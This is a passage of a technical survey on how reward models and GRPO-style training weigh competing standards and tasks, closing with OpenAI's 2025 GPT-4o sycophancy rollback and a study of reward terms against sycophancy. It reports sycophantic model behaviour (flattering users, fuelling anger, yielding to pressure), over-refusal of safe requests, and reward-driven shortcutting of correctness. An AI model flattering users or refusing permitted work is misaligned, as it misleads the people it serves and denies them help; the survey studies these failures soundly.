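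For the question about cleaners, suppose the full answer scores 2 points higher than the hedged one on usefulness and 3 points lower on caution. Usefulness is the right standard 70% of the time, so the true average gap is 0.5. A reward model estimates the gaps as 1.5 and −2.5 and gives each standard equal weight, so its average is −0.5. Its error is 1.0, within the bound of 1.3. Errors in the estimated gaps contribute 0.5 to that bound, and the error in how often each standard applies contributes 0.8. In this case the developer would gain more by finding out which standard users want than by collecting more comparisons.

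A very specific context, such as "the preferred response is the hedged one", makes judging trivial, but choosing that context is as hard as answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues expect useful contexts to be specific enough to decide a comparison but general enough to apply to many.

To test whether reward models use context, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses whose ranking depends entirely on the stated standard. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each ranks higher under its own criterion. A model that ignores the context is right half the time. The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on more than 10,000 such pairs. In a separate test using ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site, they told models to give bad responses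 higher ratings, so a model that obeyed would agree with people as rarely as possible.

| Reward model | Correct with a stated criterion | Correct with a described situation | Agreement with people when told to favour bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 90.1% | 74.8% | 39.3% |
| Mistral RM after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.8% |

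Ordinary reward models can use a stated criterion without being trained to, but they do worse when they have to infer the criterion from a situation. The last column shows how strongly their judgements still depend on a general idea of quality. UltraRM agreed with people 77.1% of the time without any added instruction, and an instruction to reverse its judgement barely changed that. Even the model trained on context followed the instruction only partly.

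On the same chatbot comparisons, the specially trained model agreed with people 77.2% of the time without context. Agreement rose to only 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and responses, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response the person chose. That last figure is too high, because the context can give away the answer. Still, it suggests that much of the remaining disagreement comes from not knowing what the person wanted.

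A few of a user's past choices can help a model infer that user's standards. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. Without a profile, their reward model agreed with the labels 52.8% of the time. Giving it a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 labelled comparisons raised agreement to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the original profile. Real users may be less consistent than a language model simulating them.

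### Following written principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to take a written principle along with the prompt and the responses. A principle might favour an encouraging tone, or concise language without jargon. The model reasons about the principle, scores each response from 1 to 5, and ranks them.

The researchers wrote 200 principles and used 150 for training. Four language models judged how well responses followed each principle, and an algorithm extracted the rankings that most of them agreed on. This produced about 4,000 training examples. The researchers used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter language model to match the agreed rankings. The training reward is a weighted sum of accuracy (0.85) and format (0.15), and the penalty for misranking two responses is larger when they are further apart.

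The RABench test uses the other 50 principles and new prompts, and includes only rankings that two human annotators accepted. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it started from and 63.0% for a leading conventional reward model. A version trained and tested without principles reached 67.4%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than RewardAnything, at 82.5%, but it was also one of the four judges that produced the answer key.

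RewardAnything scored 86.4% overall on RM-Bench, which compares polished but wrong responses with plain correct ones. The researchers gave it and the other reward models they ran the same principle, which put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation, so the comparison is reasonable. But the principle also described what RM-Bench rewards, and stating a standard helps most when you already know which one will be used for judging.

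A principle can also guide the training of a policy. Yu and colleagues wrote one long principle under which a chatbot should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and be warm and offer alternatives when it did refuse. After training with 2,000 prompts and no new preference labels, the policy refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals. Bai and colleagues had needed new training data to correct a similar tendency to refuse flatly.

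### Principles and rubrics for each prompt

Writing a suitable principle for every kind of request is a lot of work, so DeepSeek has the reward model write its own principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter language model. It reads a prompt and the responses, writes principles for judging them and then a critique, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 if not.

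A model doesn't always judge more accurately when it writes its own principles. In an early test, GPT-4o judged difficult chat comparisons correctly 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% of the time with principles it wrote itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. Developers couldn't use that filter for new prompts because it requires the right answers, but the result shows that the choice of principles affects the verdict.

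After training, the principles did help. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks, and 67.5 without the step of writing principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles for each prompt and adding up the resulting scores raised the average to 71.0. Using a second reward model to filter out poor critiques raised it to 72.8. ArmoRM averaged 69.2 on the same benchmarks.

The gain over a conventional model is mostly more even performance across tasks. A Bradley-Terry model with the same base and compatible training data averaged 68.6. It scored higher on questions with checkable answers (66.7 against 59.8) but much lower on a benchmark of varied everyday requests (57.9 against 69.0).

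Adding up scores from many sets of principles is another unweighted sum, so the set whose scores differ most between responses has the most influence. Suppose one set gives response A a 9 and response B a 3, while five other sets each give A a 5 and B a 6. A wins by 34 to 33, although five of the six sets score B higher.

Yu and colleagues object that a model which picks its own principles can't allow for people who would reasonably rank the same responses differently. The objection is fair, because DeepSeek-GRM learned to write principles that reproduce the preferences in its training data, and different labellers would have led it to different principles. It is also given the responses before it writes the principles, so the standard can change with the responses being judged.

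A rubric for a single prompt makes the criteria more concrete. The score is usually the weighted share of them that a response meets. Here is an invented rubric for the question about cleaners:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dangerous combinations | 4 | Yes | No |
| Explains what to do after an accident | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests safer ways to clean | 2 | Yes | No |
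| Gives no help with producing gas on purpose | 4 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **12** | **8** | **6** |

A rubric score is also a weighted sum, so answer C wins even though it fails the criterion that matters most for safety. A developer can turn that criterion into a veto, so that any answer that fails it scores zero. Like Llama 2's switch, the veto makes the score jump sharply if the judge is unsure whether an answer fails the criterion. The rubric is still an improvement, because anyone can see why C won and argue about the weights.

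### How well current models adapt to a stated preference

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models adjust when the prompt itself shows what the user wants. For each of 1,097 requests, they had language models write four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a version of the request that makes that response the best fit. For a request about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community workshop. Each version also has two paraphrases.

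Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The table shows four of them, including the two best. The last column shows how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a request.

| Model and method | Better response in a pair | Best of four | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3), 8B, trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
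| Qwen3, 235B, ranks all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3, 235B, scores each response alone | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on pairs and 25% of the time when picking the best of four responses. The best models therefore respond to the stated preference, but they miss the best-suited response about half the time. A small trained reward model matches a judge with nearly thirty times as many parameters and is much steadier when the wording changes. Steadiness alone doesn't show that a model follows the preference, though, since a model that ignored it altogether would rank the responses the same way every time.

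These results look much worse than the 98.5% that Pitis and colleagues reached, but their model had been trained on the same kind of data and was given the deciding criterion in its context. In RMGAP, the model has to infer a suitable style from the request and choose among four competent responses. None of the 24 combinations uses a reward model trained to follow written principles, and the large judges date from 2025, so newer or more specialised models may do better.

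RMGAP also covers only style. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored requests, and the researchers checked mathematics and code for correctness, so the benchmark never tests how a reward model weighs a friendly tone against a mistake. It still tests a basic requirement, because stating a standard in the prompt won't reliably change a reward model's scores if the model can't distinguish an explanation suited to a teenager from one suited to a lawyer.

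### What somebody still has to choose

Stating the standard solves the problem of it being hidden, if the model follows it. A developer who records whether each label was about usefulness or caution no longer has to accept the Borda count by default. Pitis and colleagues point out that the developer could instead average the scores over contexts, or decide which people's views count and how much. Others can see and criticise those decisions.

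Yu and colleagues compared different ways of writing principles and found that the most effective ones set clear priorities among goals and gave structured rules. If a principle asks for accuracy, brevity and warmth without ranking them, the reward model's training determines how conflicts between them are resolved.

The bound by Pitis and colleagues has a similar weakness. It averages score differences over contexts, which makes sense only if a point of usefulness is worth as much as a point of caution. Differences learned from comparisons don't guarantee this, because they measure how much judges agree.

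Scores from different rubrics are hard to compare because they depend on how finely each rubric divides its criteria. A developer could instead judge a summary and a code repair by one principle, such as how useful the response was to the person who asked. Chang calls this kind of shared standard a covering consideration. But RABench and RMGAP compare only responses to the same request, so a high score on either doesn't show that a model could apply such a principle evenly to summaries and code.

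It also matters who states the standard. Users should usually decide how long or how technical an answer is, and a reward model that learns this from 32 of their choices would serve them well. But the user shouldn't determine how much caution an answer about poisonous gas requires, because the gas may harm someone else.

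## How do training algorithms weigh one task against another?

A developer may have a sound score for summaries and another for bug fixes, but training uses both to update the same policy. If a parameter change would improve summaries but worsen bug fixes, the outcome depends on how strongly each task's score influences the update. The training algorithm therefore determines how much gain on one task offsets a loss on another, even if nobody has specified this.

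### The GRPO advantage

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and scores them. It then gives each response the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is the score of response $i$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's offset. Dividing by the standard deviation sets the scale, so doubling every score changes nothing. This is variance normalisation, with every prompt treated as a separate decision.

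Suppose a program scores each response 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share $p$ of the responses pass. The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and $2p(1-p)$ if it does not.

| Success rate on the prompt | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Mean size with division | Mean size without division |
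|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The prompt with a 50% success rate gets the larger push with or without the division, but the division reduces the ratio between the two pushes from 2.8 to 1.7.

We can also work out what total the algorithm is trying to increase. For a large group of responses, the average update from one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{R(x,y)-p}{s}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\nabla p,$$

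where $s$ is the standard deviation. The $-p$ drops out for the same reason that an offset does, and what remains is the direction that raises the success rate, divided by $s$. Without the division, the updates from all the prompts add up to the direction that raises the sum of their success rates, so a percentage point counts the same everywhere. With it, a point counts $1/s$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 3.3 at 90%. The algorithm is then increasing the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because the derivative of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. On this measure, going from 90% to 100% on one prompt is worth about three times as much as going from 50% to 60% on another.

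Without the division, a percentage point of success again counts equally on every task, but only if all tasks are scored on the same scale. If a pass on one task earns 10 points instead of 1, the average size of its advantages at a 50% success rate rises from 0.5 to 5. The task then has ten times as much weight in training, although its responses and their ranking are unchanged. With the division, the average size is 1.0 on either scale.

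### Should the division stay?

Dr. GRPO, a variant published in 2025, drops the division by the standard deviation. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) summarises its argument that this division inflates the advantages for prompts the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right, because their rewards have a small standard deviation. Prompts of medium difficulty then get less relative weight, although the policy may have the most to learn from them. With pass-or-fail rewards, medium prompts still get the most weight under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than they would without the division.

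When rewards are graded, the division can also magnify noise, as variance normalisation did with the poetry scores. Two responses that score 0.71 and 0.70 get advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if one were right and the other wrong.

Dr. GRPO also changes how a response's length affects its weight. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so a long response has the same total weight as a short one. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a fixed constant so that each token of a long response doesn't get too little weight. A 4,000-token response then contributes ten times as many terms as a 400-token one, which can give a task more influence just because its answers are long. Lv and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the total number of tokens in all the responses to a prompt.

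Both of Dr. GRPO's arguments are about prompts and responses within one task. In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that dropping the division causes problems between tasks. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and videos, find objects and events in them, track objects and outline them. The reward for a mathematical answer is all or nothing, while the reward for locating an object is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which may vary little from one response to the next. They argue that without the division, tasks with all-or-nothing rewards dominate and tasks with small differences in reward hardly count.

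The tasks also have different maximum rewards. Outlining an object in an image can earn up to 3 points for accuracy, because the reward adds the overlap of the boxes to two measures of how well marked points match. The video version adds a term for timing, so it can earn up to 4. These totals depend on how many terms the designers included.

### One scale for each task

Feng and colleagues keep the division but use one standard deviation for the whole task. For each task they maintain a running average of the rewards, $m_1$, and of the squared rewards, $m_2$. Each training step keeps 99% of the old value and adds 1% of the new batch's average. The advantage is then

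$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sqrt{m_2 - m_1^2}}.$$

All the prompts in a task share the same denominator, so an easy prompt doesn't gain weight from its own small spread. Multiplying all of a task's rewards by 10 also multiplies the denominator by 10, once the running averages have adjusted.

They compared this method with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same mixture of tasks. Each score below is an average over the benchmarks for one kind of task, in the unit used for that kind.

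| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | One scale per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Finding when an event happens | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Finding where an object is | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Finding both | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining an object | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

Using one scale per task did best in every row, which is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the explanation. If dropping the division lets all-or-nothing tasks dominate, Dr. GRPO should have gained on questions and lost on the visual tasks. It gained only 0.4 points on questions, and it beat GRPO on locating and tracking objects, where the rewards measure overlap. All-or-nothing tasks may still dominate when the division is dropped, but these results don't clearly show it.

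Tasks can help each other as well as compete for influence. When Feng and colleagues trained without the data on when events happen, the tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2. Leaving out questions about images lowered the score on questions about videos from 61.1 to 58.2. A developer who reduces one task's weight to help another might therefore harm both.

Lv and colleagues also use one scale per task, for a language model that works with long documents. Their nine tasks have different rewards, such as an exact match for retrieving a fact, a ranking measure for sorting passages, and overlap in wording for summaries. They compute the standard deviation $\sigma_u$ for each prompt $u$ and combine the values for all $n$ prompts in a task:

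$$\sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u \sigma_u^2}.$$

GoLongRL's formula is similar to OneThinker's, but the two can give quite different results. In a pass-or-fail task, half the prompts might have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%. Half of all responses then pass, so OneThinker's denominator, the standard deviation over the whole task, is 0.5. GoLongRL's denominator is 0.3, the standard deviation within each prompt. The mean size of an advantage is therefore 0.36 with OneThinker's formula and 0.6 with GoLongRL's. OneThinker's formula gives less weight than GoLongRL's to a task whose prompts vary in difficulty, because it counts differences between prompts as part of the spread.

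With a learned reward model, the differences between prompts' scores include each prompt's offset. Adding 5 to the scores on half of a task's prompts would therefore increase OneThinker's denominator and reduce the task's influence. GoLongRL's denominator would not change, so GoLongRL is safer for such scores.

Lv and colleagues measured the mean size of the advantages on each of the nine tasks, then calculated how much these means varied relative to their average. The variation was 0.54 with Dr. GRPO, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with one scale per task. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim that dropping the division makes the pushes more unequal. The pushes are still unequal with GRPO because its advantages are smaller on average when a task is very easy or very hard, as in the pass-or-fail example.

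More equal pushes made only a modest difference to the trained model. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0 on long-document benchmarks before this training, 62.2 after training with GRPO and 63.0 with the new method. The 0.8-point gain over GRPO comes from the task scales together with a second change, which weights prompts by difficulty. If a share $\hat p$ of the responses to a prompt succeed, the method multiplies positive advantages by $e^{0.5-\hat p}$ and divides negative ones by it. At a success rate of 25%, this raises the advantage of a success by 28% and shrinks that of a failure by 22%. This weighting partly conflicts with the argument for Dr. GRPO that very hard prompts already get too much weight.

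Even when tasks have equal scales, those with more prompts have more influence. GoLongRL's data contains 7,908 prompts for retrieving facts and 120 for summarising, and training samples them in proportion, so retrieval would still have about 66 times the weight of summarising. Lv and colleagues included few summarising prompts because good source material was scarce, not because they considered summaries less important.

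### Prompts that produce no update

If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy, except through any drift penalty. With eight responses per prompt and a success rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at a success rate of 50% but 43% at 90% or 10%. If a developer samples 100 prompts from a task with a 50% success rate and 100 from a task with a 90% success rate, about 99 prompts from the first and 57 from the second will have nonzero advantages.

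In GRPO, a prompt produces no update when all its sampled answers receive the same reward. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Task GRPO* that this can defeat an attempt to help a weak task. In one experiment, the training program raised the weight of whichever tasks were lagging. It gave ARC, a pattern-finding task, an average weight of about 80%, but only about 45% of the prompts that produced an update came from ARC. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts with identical rewards and draws new ones. This keeps the batch full, but the replacements tend to come from the tasks that produce updates most often.

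The remedy is to set each task's share of the prompts that remain after some are discarded. The sampler has a target number of useful prompts for each task and keeps drawing until it reaches that target or a limit. It starts with extra prompts from tasks that usually lose many, which reduces the number of rounds.

They combine this sampler with changing task weights. Setting the weights by average reward alone worked badly, because nearly all the weight went to the weakest task until another became weaker. They therefore also use the latest improvement:

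$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the average reward on task $k$, $I_k$ is how much the last update improved the training objective for that task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A task gains weight when its $s_k$ is below the weighted average. A large $\lambda$ favours the task with the lowest reward, and a small one favours tasks that are improving slowly. The program can't use the GRPO loss in place of $J_k$, because the loss can be zero both when all the responses are right and when all are wrong.

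The researchers first trained a three-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle: ARC, arithmetic problems called Countdown and logic puzzles called Zebra.

| Method | Accuracy on the weakest task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with changing weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the new sampler only | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% on the weakest task, and Ramesh and colleagues also report a higher average than with GRPO or DAPO. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore comes from replacing prompts that produce no update, which DAPO already does. Changing the weights without the sampler improved performance on the weakest task but lowered the average by eight points.

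The trade-off was clearer with nine tasks (an easy, medium and hard version of each puzzle). At $\lambda = 1.2$, the weakest task reached 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, but raising $\lambda$ lowered the average across tasks. The researchers also trained on one kind of puzzle after another, as developers of some released models do with whole domains. This gave a best result of 41.1% on the weakest task, and the model lost some of its ability on the earlier puzzles.

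The method also worked with a seven-billion-parameter model on a more varied mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions. Accuracy on the weakest task was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with the new method at $\lambda = 0.2$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, accuracy on the weakest task was 33.1%, but the average across tasks was better.

Protecting the weakest task requires comparing levels across tasks, as the leximin rule does. These tasks all have answers that a program can check, so the developer can at least compare percentages. Ramesh and colleagues say they haven't established how the method behaves without checkable rewards. With a learned reward model, adding a constant to every score on bug fixes would raise $J_k$ and make the method move weight away from bug fixes, even though the policy had not changed.

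A task may score 40% because the policy has neglected it, or because many of its reference answers are wrong. In the second case, the reward stays low and the improvement stays near zero, so the task keeps gaining weight without benefit. The weights also depend on how the developer divides the tasks. If a model solves 90% of easy Zebra puzzles and 30% of hard ones, a single task with equal numbers of each scores 60%, whereas splitting them creates a task that scores 30%. In the nine-task experiment, the hard Zebra puzzles were the weakest task, and large values of $\lambda$ concentrated the gains there.

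### Several rewards on one prompt

A single response can also have several rewards, for instance one for being correct and one for being short enough. Developers usually add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this discards information. Suppose a prompt has two responses. If one earns both rewards and the other neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If one earns a single reward and the other none, they are 1 and 0. After GRPO's division the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues get 0.71 and −0.71, because they use the version of the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$.)

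They normalise each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(R_{k,1},\dots,R_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{k,1},\dots,R_{k,G})},$$

where $R_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. In the two cases above, the better response now gets 2 and 1. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

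Adding first can also hide differences within a group. Here are four responses to one mathematics problem, with equal weights and before the final rescaling:

| Response | Correct | Short enough | Total | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

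If the rewards are added before they are normalised, a correct answer that runs too long gets the same advantage as a short wrong one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and puts the correct answer ahead, but only because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If two responses were correct but long and one was short but wrong, the short wrong one would get 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42. Separate normalisation therefore favours whichever quality is rarer among the responses, which may not be the one the developer values.

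GDPO does not always recover the information that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three responses, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. Each total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would. Each reward is 1 where the other is 0, so their normalised values are equal and opposite and add up to zero.

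GDPO still performed better overall in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When the responses to a prompt differ only in format, the division enlarges that small difference. Without it, the updates for format are small compared with those for correctness.

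In mathematics, the rewards were for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, a small DeepSeek model got 29.8% right before training, but 91.5% of its responses were too long. GRPO reduced the share of long responses to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced the share to 6.5%, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 29.4%. The differences were smaller on other tests, and with larger models GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

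Liu and colleagues also found that a reward's weight is a poor guide to its influence. Both algorithms learned to write short responses within about 100 steps, at the expense of correctness, because short responses are easier to produce than correct ones. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses ran too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that rule and GDPO, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

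Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that GDPO keeps optimising goals the policy has almost reached. For example, if 15 of 16 responses have the right format, the other one gets a format advantage of −3.9, which can outweigh its advantage for a correct answer. They multiply each normalised reward by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward as a share of its possible range and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls as $s$ rises. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward averaging 95% of its range is multiplied by 0.05, and a correctness reward averaging 40% is multiplied by 0.6.

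In mathematics, this rule improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, most of which used one training run per method. The rule suits formatting better than safety. If 95% of answers about household cleaners are already safe, it would cut the weight on safety to a twentieth, even though the remaining 5% may hurt somebody.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published in September, offer a competing answer. They keep the total of the raw rewards in the numerator, which preserves the weights the developer chose, and change only the denominator. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, and the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. A reward with a wide range can dominate that sum. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one supplies 91% of it, although that reward is only weakly related to the other two. They replace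 each covariance with the correlation, $\rho_{lm}$, which has no units:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l \big(R_{l,i} - \operatorname{mean}(R_{l,1},\dots,R_{l,G})\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

When rewards tend to rise together, the denominator grows and the update shrinks. When they pull against each other, the update grows.

In tests on coding problems with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the best average at all four model sizes. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, solved 51.5% of the problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. At the other sizes, CorrGRPO led GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Hu and colleagues also report gains over GRPO on calling tools and resisting malicious instructions, but they compare CorrGRPO with GDPO only on coding.

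CorrGRPO doesn't solve the problem Liu and colleagues started from. In the table of four responses, it gives A, B and C 0.27 each because their totals are the same. It also makes the scale of the marks matter again. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the numerator by 10 and leaves the correlations unchanged, so a task marked out of 10 gets advantages ten times as large as the same task marked out of 1. With only one reward, the denominator is 1 and the advantage is the same as in Dr. GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained their coding models only on coding problems, so no other task could get too little weight. A developer who used CorrGRPO on a mixture of summaries and bug fixes would still have to choose a scale for each.

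## What have these choices done to trained models?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update included a new reward, but OpenAI also changed several other things, so this is weak evidence of that reward's effect. Most reports from developers have the same weakness. Experiments that add or remove one reward at a time give stronger evidence, but usually on much smaller models.

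### A reward from user feedback

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of the user and fresher data. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when this didn't serve them. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

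OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. For example, suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 1.0 point higher than praise, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Criticism still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but praise leads by 0.2 after all three, so training makes praise more likely.

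A thumbs-up is also better evidence of a good answer when the user asked for a bug fix, which they can run, than when they asked for advice about a quarrel, where they may press it because the answer took their side. If the signal has the same weight for every task, a developer who relies on it for code has to rely on it for quarrels too. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that far more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it doesn't break down the effect by task.

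OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because some of its tests used the same kind of signal. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the model. A flattering model can do well on all of these. OpenAI's other evaluations of behaviour also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

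OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

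The update almost certainly caused the change in behaviour, but the role of the thumbs reward is much less clear. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and hasn't published a comparison with the same update without the new reward.

### Splitting the reward to reduce sycophancy

A developer could instead reward a model directly for sticking to the evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that an ordinary reward model can't distinguish between agreeing with a user because the evidence supports them and agreeing because the user insisted. They replaced the single learned score with five terms.

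They built 800 groups of training examples from questions in mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each question comes with two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. The user then asserts one of the answers, sometimes as a student and sometimes as a Nobel laureate. The researchers first record how a model answers from each passage without any pressure. A small classifier then estimates whether this earlier answer implies or contradicts the response under pressure. The terms are:

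- Pressure resistance: the response doesn't contradict the earlier answer.
- Use of evidence: the earlier answer implies the response.
- Position: if the evidence opposes the user, the response takes the side of the evidence.
- Agreement, which is subtracted: the response hedges or repeats the user's opinion.
- Correctness: the same formula as the use of evidence, but only for mathematics and physics.

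The researchers add the terms with fixed weights and train with GRPO. They then removed one term at a time from the reward for Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same model each time:

| Term removed | Shift under pressure (lower is better) | Match with the earlier answer (higher is better) | Difference between answers to opposite evidence (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
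|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Use of evidence | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing a reward term mostly harms one measure and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Because the runs differ only in that term, this is good evidence that each term affects what the model learns. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the measures use the same classifier as the rewards and similar formulas, so you would expect a model's score for something to fall when you stop rewarding it. Two of the five terms, use of evidence and correctness, are the same quantity on factual questions, so there they act as one term with a larger weight.

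Training reduced Llama 3.1's shift under pressure on opinion questions from 0.068 to 0.031, but barely changed it on factual questions, where it was 0.030 before and 0.031 after. Mohsin and colleagues report the same four results for the trained model on both kinds of question, so one set may be an average or a mistake. In the main text, they interpret a higher match with the earlier answer as more faithfulness to the evidence, but in an appendix they interpret it as less sensitivity to the evidence.

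An outside test, SycophancyEval, provides better evidence. In one part, the question comes with a suggested wrong answer, a kind of pressure that the training data didn't contain. In five models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by about 16 points, from between 69% and 80% to between 53% and 64%. The effect of the training therefore extended beyond the kinds of pressure in its data, but the models still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time.

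These comparisons don't show that splitting the reward caused the improvement. The new reward uses the model's answer without pressure, which an ordinary reward model is never given. A single learned score with the same information might do as well, but Mohsin and colleagues compare the full method only with the original models and with versions that lack a part. Contrary to their claim, a sycophantic response and an honest one can also get the same total when their terms differ, because the differences can cancel in the sum.

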